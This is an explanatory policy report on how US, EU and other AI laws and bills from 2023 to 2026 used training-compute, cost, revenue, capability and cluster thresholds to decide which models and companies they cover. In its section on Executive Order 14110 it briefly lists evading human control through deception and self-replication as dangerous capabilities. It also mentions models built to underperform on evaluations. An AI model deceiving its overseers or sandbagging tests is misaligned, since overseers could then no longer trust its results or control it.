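# How AI laws and bills combined compute, cost and capability criteria, 2023 to 2026

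## What a legal trigger is and the criteria it can use

The trigger in a law on advanced artificial intelligence is the condition, set out in the law's definitions, that determines which models, companies or systems its duties cover. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers and officials in the United States, the European Union and several other countries built triggers from a few criteria: the amount of computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue or spending, what the model can do, what people use it for, and the speed of the computers involved.

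The trigger determines only who has duties under the law. Lawmakers choose the duties separately, such as publishing a safety plan, testing a model for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules and found that they largely agree on the duties but differ on what to govern.

Without a trigger, a student who trains a small model on a laptop would have the same legal duties as OpenAI. Older fields of law routinely use thresholds to separate such cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, lists several: US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations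 for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a special category for the most advanced AI models. They disagree on what to call it ("dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU, "frontier models" nearly everywhere else) and on which models it should cover.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the drafter's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the law should apply, and what it should then require. The trigger is the metric together with its value. The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the more crudely a metric indicates risk, the less costly and less final the duties based on it should be.

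### The criteria

| Criterion | What it measures | When the figure is known | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Total operations used to train a model, in FLOP | Estimate before training, firm figure at the end | The developer; a cloud provider can check |
| Cost test | Money spent on the compute for training a model | Budget before training, final bill after | The developer and whoever sent the bill |
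| Revenue test | The developer's gross revenue, usually with its affiliates | Once the year's accounts close, whatever the company is training | The company; everyone, if it publishes accounts |
| Expenditure test | The developer's total spending on AI development over a period | At the end of the period | Mostly the company alone |
| Capability criterion | What a model can do, on benchmarks, evaluations or expert judgement | Partly during training, mostly after | The developer first, then outsiders with access |
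| Use-based criterion | Where a system is at work, such as hiring, credit or health care | At deployment, sometimes earlier | The company using the system, often not the developer |
| Cluster threshold | The speed of a group of linked machines, in FLOP/s | Once the machines are in place, before any training | The owner or operator of the data centre |

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that a computer performs over a whole job, while FLOP/s is how many it performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A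 cluster threshold is based only on speed, so it applies even if nobody ever trains a large model on the machines.

The column on timing shows when a developer can know that a law covers its model, which limits what the law can require. The California working group calls this "determination time" and points out that a legislature can hardly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law covers its model. Capability and use criteria both have this problem, but compute and cost criteria mostly avoid it because developers budget for large training runs in advance.

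A trigger depends on a company's honesty if only that company can measure the figure and it would rather stay below the threshold. The working group points to earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rules covered them and widespread "null compliance" followed. Capability criteria are especially vulnerable to this problem. Heim and Koessler note that developers can choose which evaluations to run, or build a model that does badly on the test but well at the underlying skill, and that even an honest tester would struggle to prove that a model lacks a capability.

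Revenue and expenditure tests differ from the other criteria because they describe a company rather than a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. The California working group was wary of general measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models (its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek), and a size test may also cover a large company from another industry that is only trying AI out. An expenditure test limited to AI development would leave out that large company, but it could still miss the small firm.

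### Counting training compute

For a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter and token on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

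OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

A model's parameter count alone can be a very poor guide to its training compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brings its training compute to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

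The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips reached. The Commission applies it to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

Both routes leave open which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk data, because the fine-tuning that follows usually added around 1% and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a burden. That figure is from 2024, and the later stages of training have since come to use much more compute because of reasoning models. The Commission, following the EU's AI Act, counts cumulative compute for the largest models. It includes compute used to generate non-public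 synthetic training data, even samples that were discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the new one learned to imitate. It accepts estimates within a 30% margin, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used just over 10^25.

Three numbers recur in the legal texts: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26. The table lists them alongside some well-known models. The model figures, except GPT-3's, are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

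| Training compute (FLOP) | Legal line or model |
|---|---|
| **10^23** | EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model |
| 3.15 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| **10^25** | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| **10^26** | US Executive Order 14110; California's SB 1047 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (2025), speculative |
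| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 (2025) |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) |

Some of these figures are uncertain. When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It considers 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations plausible for Claude Opus 4, so an outsider can't tell whether that model is above or below the 10^26 threshold.

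There are few newer estimates for the largest training runs. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, somebody should have passed 10^27 FLOP within about six months of Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lack of larger models to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Developers may also be disclosing less. The hardware for runs of Grok 4's size exists. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month, or nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

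### Why drafters chose compute

Compute appealed to drafters because it is measurable and correlated with capability. It is a single number, comparable across different hardware, and a developer can calculate it from its plans before the training run starts. A cloud provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The link to capability comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also describes a political advantage. Training the most advanced models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

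Compute correlates only loosely with risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute tracks prediction error, error tracks capabilities, and capabilities track risk, but none of these links is tight. Capabilities can improve in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. Risk also depends, among other things, on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their ranking of metrics, they rate compute "medium" for correlation with risk, below capability evaluations, but "high" for ease of measurement, compared with "medium" for evaluations.

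Both papers recommend compute as an easy-to-apply first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with capability evaluations then determining what the developer must do. The California working group was more sceptical, but concluded that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as this kind of filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also allows for evaluations to bring in models that the compute threshold misses. The filter's reliability depends on the scaling laws that link training compute to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that years of ever-larger pre-training runs made AI progress fairly predictable for regulators. As more capability comes from other sources, such as extra computation while a model answers a question, training compute reveals less about what the model can do.

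### "And", "or", and the two ways to miss

Most drafters ended up with more than one criterion, and then the conjunction matters as much as the numbers. A joint test requires all its conditions ("and"). An alternative test requires only one ("or"). Suppose a bill has two lines, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, and consider three invented companies:

- a large AI lab, with a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $4 billion;
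- a start-up, with a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $20 million;
- a bank, whose biggest model took 10^22 FLOP and whose revenue is $10 billion.

The bill covers only the lab if its conditions are joined by "and", but all three, including the bank, if they are joined by "or". Adding a condition with "and" can only shorten the list of covered companies, while adding one with "or" can only lengthen it. An "and" test is also easier to escape, because a company needs to stay under only one of the thresholds.

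The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a joint test for whether a model counts as general-purpose, which combines training compute above 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate language, images or video. The amended version of California's SB 1047 combined the amount of compute with its cost.

A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers models or companies that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, and under-inclusive when it misses some that do. If the danger in the example lies in very large models, the "or" test is over-inclusive because it covers the bank, and the "and" test is under-inclusive because it misses the start-up. Critics of compute thresholds make both complaints. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* gives the example of large models for climate science, materials research or public health, which could cross a threshold without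 being especially dangerous. Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models that are dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. No plausible compute threshold for general-purpose models would cover a tool like that. Among general-purpose models, the usual example of under-inclusion became DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained Chinese model of late 2024.

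Moving a compute threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time while missing a growing number of capable models. More developers cross it as chips get cheaper and training runs grow. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and, extrapolating the trend, expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every nine months, so models below the threshold become as capable as those it was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold, to keep it matched to a level of capability, and to raise it, to avoid covering small developers.

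Laws could also use a threshold that changes over time. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to mandate a definition based on capabilities that changes with the technology. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) tests a simpler version, a threshold of one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, and finds that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in the median forecast. That number is manageable, but developers planning a training run would no longer know in advance whether the law covers it, because that would depend on how much compute a rival had used, which developers increasingly keep secret.

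## US Executive Order 14110: a capability definition applied through a compute number

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order assigns tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies, because it required the Commerce Department to make them report on their most powerful AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes these models by their capabilities in one place and by the amount of compute used to train them in another.

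The description by capability is in section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that:

- learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

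The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities meets the definition even if safeguards block their use, for example by making it refuse to help with a pathogen.

Section 4.2(b), which contains the compute numbers, told the Commerce Department to set and regularly update "technical conditions" for the models that companies must report. Until the department set them, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not avoid the duty by training in whole-number arithmetic.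 A separate condition covered large computing clusters.

### Why the definition needed a number

Without a compute threshold, a company would have struggled to apply the definition. It would have had to judge what a "high level" of performance at a dangerous task is, and how much work an "easy" modification involves. It would also have had to judge this before the model existed, since the duty began when a company showed an intent to develop one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in TIME's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues more generally that a qualitative test with several parts leaves companies too uncertain. With a compute threshold, a company could check its own training plan.

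The order's compute threshold and its capability definition do not cover the same models. CNAS (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of what the order calls a dual-use foundation model, but GPT-4's estimated training compute is about a fifth of the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The order also leaves unclear whether a model had to meet the definition as well as exceed the number. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that section 4.2(b) never mentions the definition, while the reports concern only dual-use foundation models. The likely explanation, according to the firm, is that any model above either number necessarily meets the definition. That is plausible at 10^26, but much less so at the number for biological models. A model trained mostly on protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data" and is not useful across a wide range of contexts.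 If both tests applied, the biological number would have covered almost no models, so the drafters probably meant the numbers to apply on their own.

The required reports covered capability. Companies had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the test topics overlapped heavily with the definition's examples. The compute number therefore worked much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, but the order lacked a second step. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed.

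### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for either number. Officials gave the press a rough explanation of the larger one. CIO Dive quotes a senior official who understood that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation. Scharre, who attended a briefing, likewise told TIME that the administration set it to miss current models but probably cover the next state-of-the-art ones.

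So the administration picked 10^26 by looking at existing models and setting the threshold somewhat higher. Neither account says that models become dangerous at that point. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary, which is fair if "arbitrary" means that the number doesn't correspond to any particular risk.

The forecast behind it was reasonable. TIME cited Epoch AI's finding that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase over GPT-4 would take about 14 months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a model would have crossed the threshold around May 2024.

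The number was also circulating in Washington before the order, mainly through RAND, a non-profit research organisation. In April 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, and suggested 10^27 "bit operations" as an example threshold. By June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his example was 10^26 operations. The change may be mostly in the units. If "bit operations" means operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, 10^27 comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations on the 16-bit numbers common in training.

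Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott, another RAND researcher who had worked in the White House, proposed 10^26 to the Senate as a threshold for security requirements in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before", which is essentially the reason officials later gave.

RAND's share in writing the order is disputed. A hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), accuses RAND of playing an "outsized role" in the order, particularly in section 4. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The testimonies show that RAND staff had proposed both the number and the legal basis months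 before the order, but not who put either into it.

The origin of the biological threshold is less well documented. Neither the order nor the Commerce Department's later proposal explains the choice of 10^23, and no drafter appears to have explained it publicly. The figure is a thousandth of the general threshold and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Biological weapons were certainly a concern, though. Alstott warned in his testimony that AI could eventually let a lone actor cause a pandemic, and he wanted stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

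The drafters probably set a separate number for biology because a specialised model can become very good at it with far less compute than a general model needs, so the 10^26 threshold would have missed such a model. The drug-discovery tool MegaSyn shows the same problem in chemistry. This would explain why the number should be lower, but not why the drafters chose 10^23 over 10^22 or 10^24.

### What companies had to report, and under what power

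Under section 4.2(a), companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters that a thief would need to copy the model), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

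The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, still expected an American developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

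A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress grants that power, as Morrison Foerster explains. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of whether US industry can support that defence.

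Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told TIME that using the act to compel disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to a legal challenge. He didn't expect one, because nearly all the affected companies were already cooperating with the government voluntarily. He thought the government would have a weaker legal case if it tried to use the act against an unsafe model.

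Republicans also objected to Biden's use of the act. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent, saying he had used emergency powers for AI reporting but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had written a regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, BIS proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024).

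Companies would notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

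BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that "training" includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training. It did not say whether a developer must add up the operations from several runs on the same model. BIS left the biological threshold out of the proposed regulation and said it would handle the models covered by that threshold in a separate survey.

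The proposal also came close to making the compute number the only trigger. The regulation itself requires a notification for "any AI model training run" above 10^26, although the introduction says the rule is for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, which suggests a joint test. The capability definition matters only after the notification, when BIS asks its questions. A company training a climate model above the threshold would therefore have had to notify BIS, even if the model was useless for weapons or hacking.

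BIS had to justify the reporting requirements in terms of defence because of their legal basis. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know which ones existed and how reliable and secure they were. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using them. This purpose is broader than catching dangerous models, and it makes the crude compute threshold easier to defend, because a model can matter to the defence industry without being dangerous.

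BIS accepted public comments until 11 October and asked for views on the computing thresholds, which it expected to update as the technology advanced. It noted that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which suggests that it was considering raising the thresholds. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

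### Did any model cross the line?

No publicly released model is known to have exceeded the 10^26 threshold while the order was in force, though some accounts are vague or seem to conflict. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It also estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, but that estimate covers both models and computing clusters, so it doesn't show that anyone had trained a model that large. The same month, SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* reported that no public model exceeded the threshold, though some companies had probably started building one that would.

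xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after the order ended, was well above the order's reporting threshold. It came about nine months later than the six-month doubling trend implied. A training run of that size takes months to prepare and carry out, so much of the work must have happened while the order still applied. Since companies had to report planned and ongoing training, xAI probably had to report the model to the government before its release. Whether it did isn't public, because the Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential.

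### The "regulating math" objection

In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz criticized the threshold of 10^26 operations on a podcast. SecurityWeek quotes him asking what would happen if that were "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". He objected to the government limiting "how much math you're allowed to do", and to the assumption that only a few big companies would ever build the most capable models. By then he was also criticizing SB 1047, a California bill that used the same threshold.

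This misdescribes the executive order, which did not require permission to use more than 10^26 operations. A company with a cancer model of that size would have had to report it and could then have continued. The cancer example does show a real weakness, since the amount of compute doesn't indicate what a model is for. It would have been a stronger example against the biological threshold, which a cancer model trained mainly on genetic sequences would have reached with a thousandth of the compute.

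Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, told SecurityWeek it was a "legitimate criticism" that the thresholds don't capture exactly what lawmakers want, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill, defended the 10^26 threshold as a way to exclude models that existing evidence shows can't cause critical harm. That is a better defense than claiming that models become dangerous at 10^26, but it gets weaker as smaller models improve.

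Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and expected the thresholds to fail. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, believed that drafters had chosen the metric in good faith but that it was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with less compute. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, as the chipmaker Nvidia had when it designed chips to fall just under US export limits.

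### Revocation

The proposed rule was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, within hours of taking office, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, and the interim numbers no longer applied.

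A later president could still order similar reporting without a new law, because BIS had relied on authority under the Defense Production Act that an older executive order had delegated to the Commerce Department. The Trump administration itself moved back towards federal scrutiny of models. In May 2026, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported on a draft order that would ask companies to submit advanced models to federal agencies for review. The number 10^26 also remained in use after Biden's order ended, in the laws of California and South Korea.

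## Computing-cluster thresholds for reporting and customer checks

Executive Order 14110 also placed duties on people who might never train a model. Section 4.2(a)(ii) required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power to the government.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, owners had to report a cluster that met three conditions:

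- its machines were all in one data centre;
- network links of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines;
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, so the networking condition excluded large collections of machines whose connections were too slow for them to work on one model together. The speed condition was based on the hardware's peak speed, so owners had to report even idle machines.

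BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge, wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to develop dual-use foundation models. It could also have used the reports as a cross-check, for example by questioning a company that reported 100,000 new chips but no training plans.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a different definition. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that it raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would exclude clusters with slower links. But the proposal, published in the Federal Register, also dropped the single-data-centre condition, so a company could no longer avoid the threshold by splitting its machines between two buildings joined by fast enough links. BIS also specified that computing speed be measured "without sparsity". Nvidia advertises doubled speeds for recent chips that can skip part of the arithmetic when half the numbers are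 zeros in a fixed pattern, but developers rarely train large models that way.

In its proposal, BIS listed the topics that its follow-up questions had to address. The list did not mention clusters, although the order required owners to report a cluster's location and computing power. The list was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked about them.

### What 10^20 operations per second means in chips

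Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, has a peak speed of about 989 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold therefore works out at

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

That result depends on the precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

| How to count an H100's speed | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
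|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The 2024 proposal ruled out the last row, but neither it nor the order specifies whether to use the first or the second row. The words "for training AI" suggest using the precision in which developers train models. In 2023 they mostly used 16-bit, though some have since moved much of the work to 8-bit.

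This became a practical problem in September 2024, the month of BIS's proposal, when xAI announced that it had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. The cluster's peak speed is about 1% below the threshold at 16-bit precision (9.89 × 10^19 operations per second) but nearly double the threshold at 8-bit.

The cluster threshold roughly matches the order's threshold for models. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, and would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

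A smaller cluster can also reach 10^26 operations if it runs for longer. At the same utilisation, about 32,500 H100s would take 90 days, and their owner would not have had to report a cluster of that size. This made little difference for American developers, because they had to report the training run itself.

The largest clusters soon passed the threshold. xAI had doubled its Memphis cluster to about 200,000 chips by early 2025. Lee calculated that the Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP a month, which averages about 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second. That rate of actual work is almost twice the threshold, and the site's peak speed must be higher.

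By 2026 a single purchase could include enough chips to exceed the order's cluster threshold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 advanced chips for the Chinese company Tencent, though none had shipped by May. If these were all Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, they would come to about 1.5 times the threshold. Like the order's compute threshold, the cluster threshold would have needed regular updates.

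### Customer checks by cloud providers

Developers can rent computing power instead of owning a cluster, so the order also covered cloud services. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty concerned only foreign customers because its legal basis was a national emergency over foreign hacking, declared under emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

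An American company had to report if it had either a model above 10^26 operations or a large enough cluster. The interim trigger used the same two thresholds, but a foreign customer's training run counted only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations *and* the customer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. The 90-day run on 32,500 H100s would therefore not have counted, and neither would a far larger run split between two data centres.

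Foreign resellers of American cloud services presented another gap, because the US provider may not know who the final customer is. The order told Commerce to require US providers to make their resellers verify every foreign customer's identity. Resellers would have to keep:

- the customer's name, address, email and telephone number;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
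- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times.

These identity checks had no compute threshold, so even a foreign customer renting one small server would go through them unless Commerce exempted the provider for that reseller or type of account.

Commerce proposed rules to carry out both instructions in January 2024. It combined them with a plan for US providers to check their foreign customers, which originated in an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The obvious objection is that a duty on American providers gives foreign customers, especially those with something to hide, a reason to rent elsewhere. Commerce had not adopted the rules when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, so it never had to resolve this objection. The revocation also left the cluster-reporting proposal unfinished.

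California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to carry out know-your-customer checks. The bill reused the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but not its single-data-centre condition. The duty would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, so operators would not have had to check someone renting one small server. Unlike the federal plan, it would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

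According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the operator had to identify such customers and assess their plans for a covered model. The state's Attorney General could ask for records showing that the operator had made these checks, but not for the customer files, a limit that partly addresses the privacy objection to such checks.

A court could fine an operator $50,000 for each violation of the customer-check rules, even if it caused no harm, whereas a developer that broke the bill's main safety duties risked a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The veto ended the proposal, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, does not require customer checks.

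### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

US export rules had a related gap. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that export rules did not cover such services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

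On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule sets a capacity threshold of 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), although the rule's opening text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers only to a "significant volume" of computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than that capacity to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

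TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure that BIS already used for individual chips. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

H100 at 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H100 at 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

This solves the precision problem in the 2023 definition, since halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the total unchanged. The threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's similar estimate of about 750.

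At 16-bit precision, that threshold is about 130 times lower than the 2023 cluster threshold. A company renting 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and about a year to reach 10^25, so the threshold is poorly suited to identifying frontier training runs. It fits better with BIS's stated aim of restricting the power to run advanced models as well as train them, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

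The rule also differs in counting the access given to customers of concern rather than a data centre's total capacity. A data centre with 100,000 chips stays below the threshold if it rents only 500 H100s to one Chinese company and has no other customers of concern. It is less clear how the rule treats a data centre with several such customers. BIS's opening text refers to access for "an entity", while WilmerHale describes a count of the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would be below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second.

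BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that operate as a single pool, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them. The only exception based on use is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS says these systems don't pose the same security threat.

The customer checks go further than those in the earlier proposals. A chip seller must get information from the foreign data centre about its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a seller may have to look at its customers' customers, since the rule covers a company outside China that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

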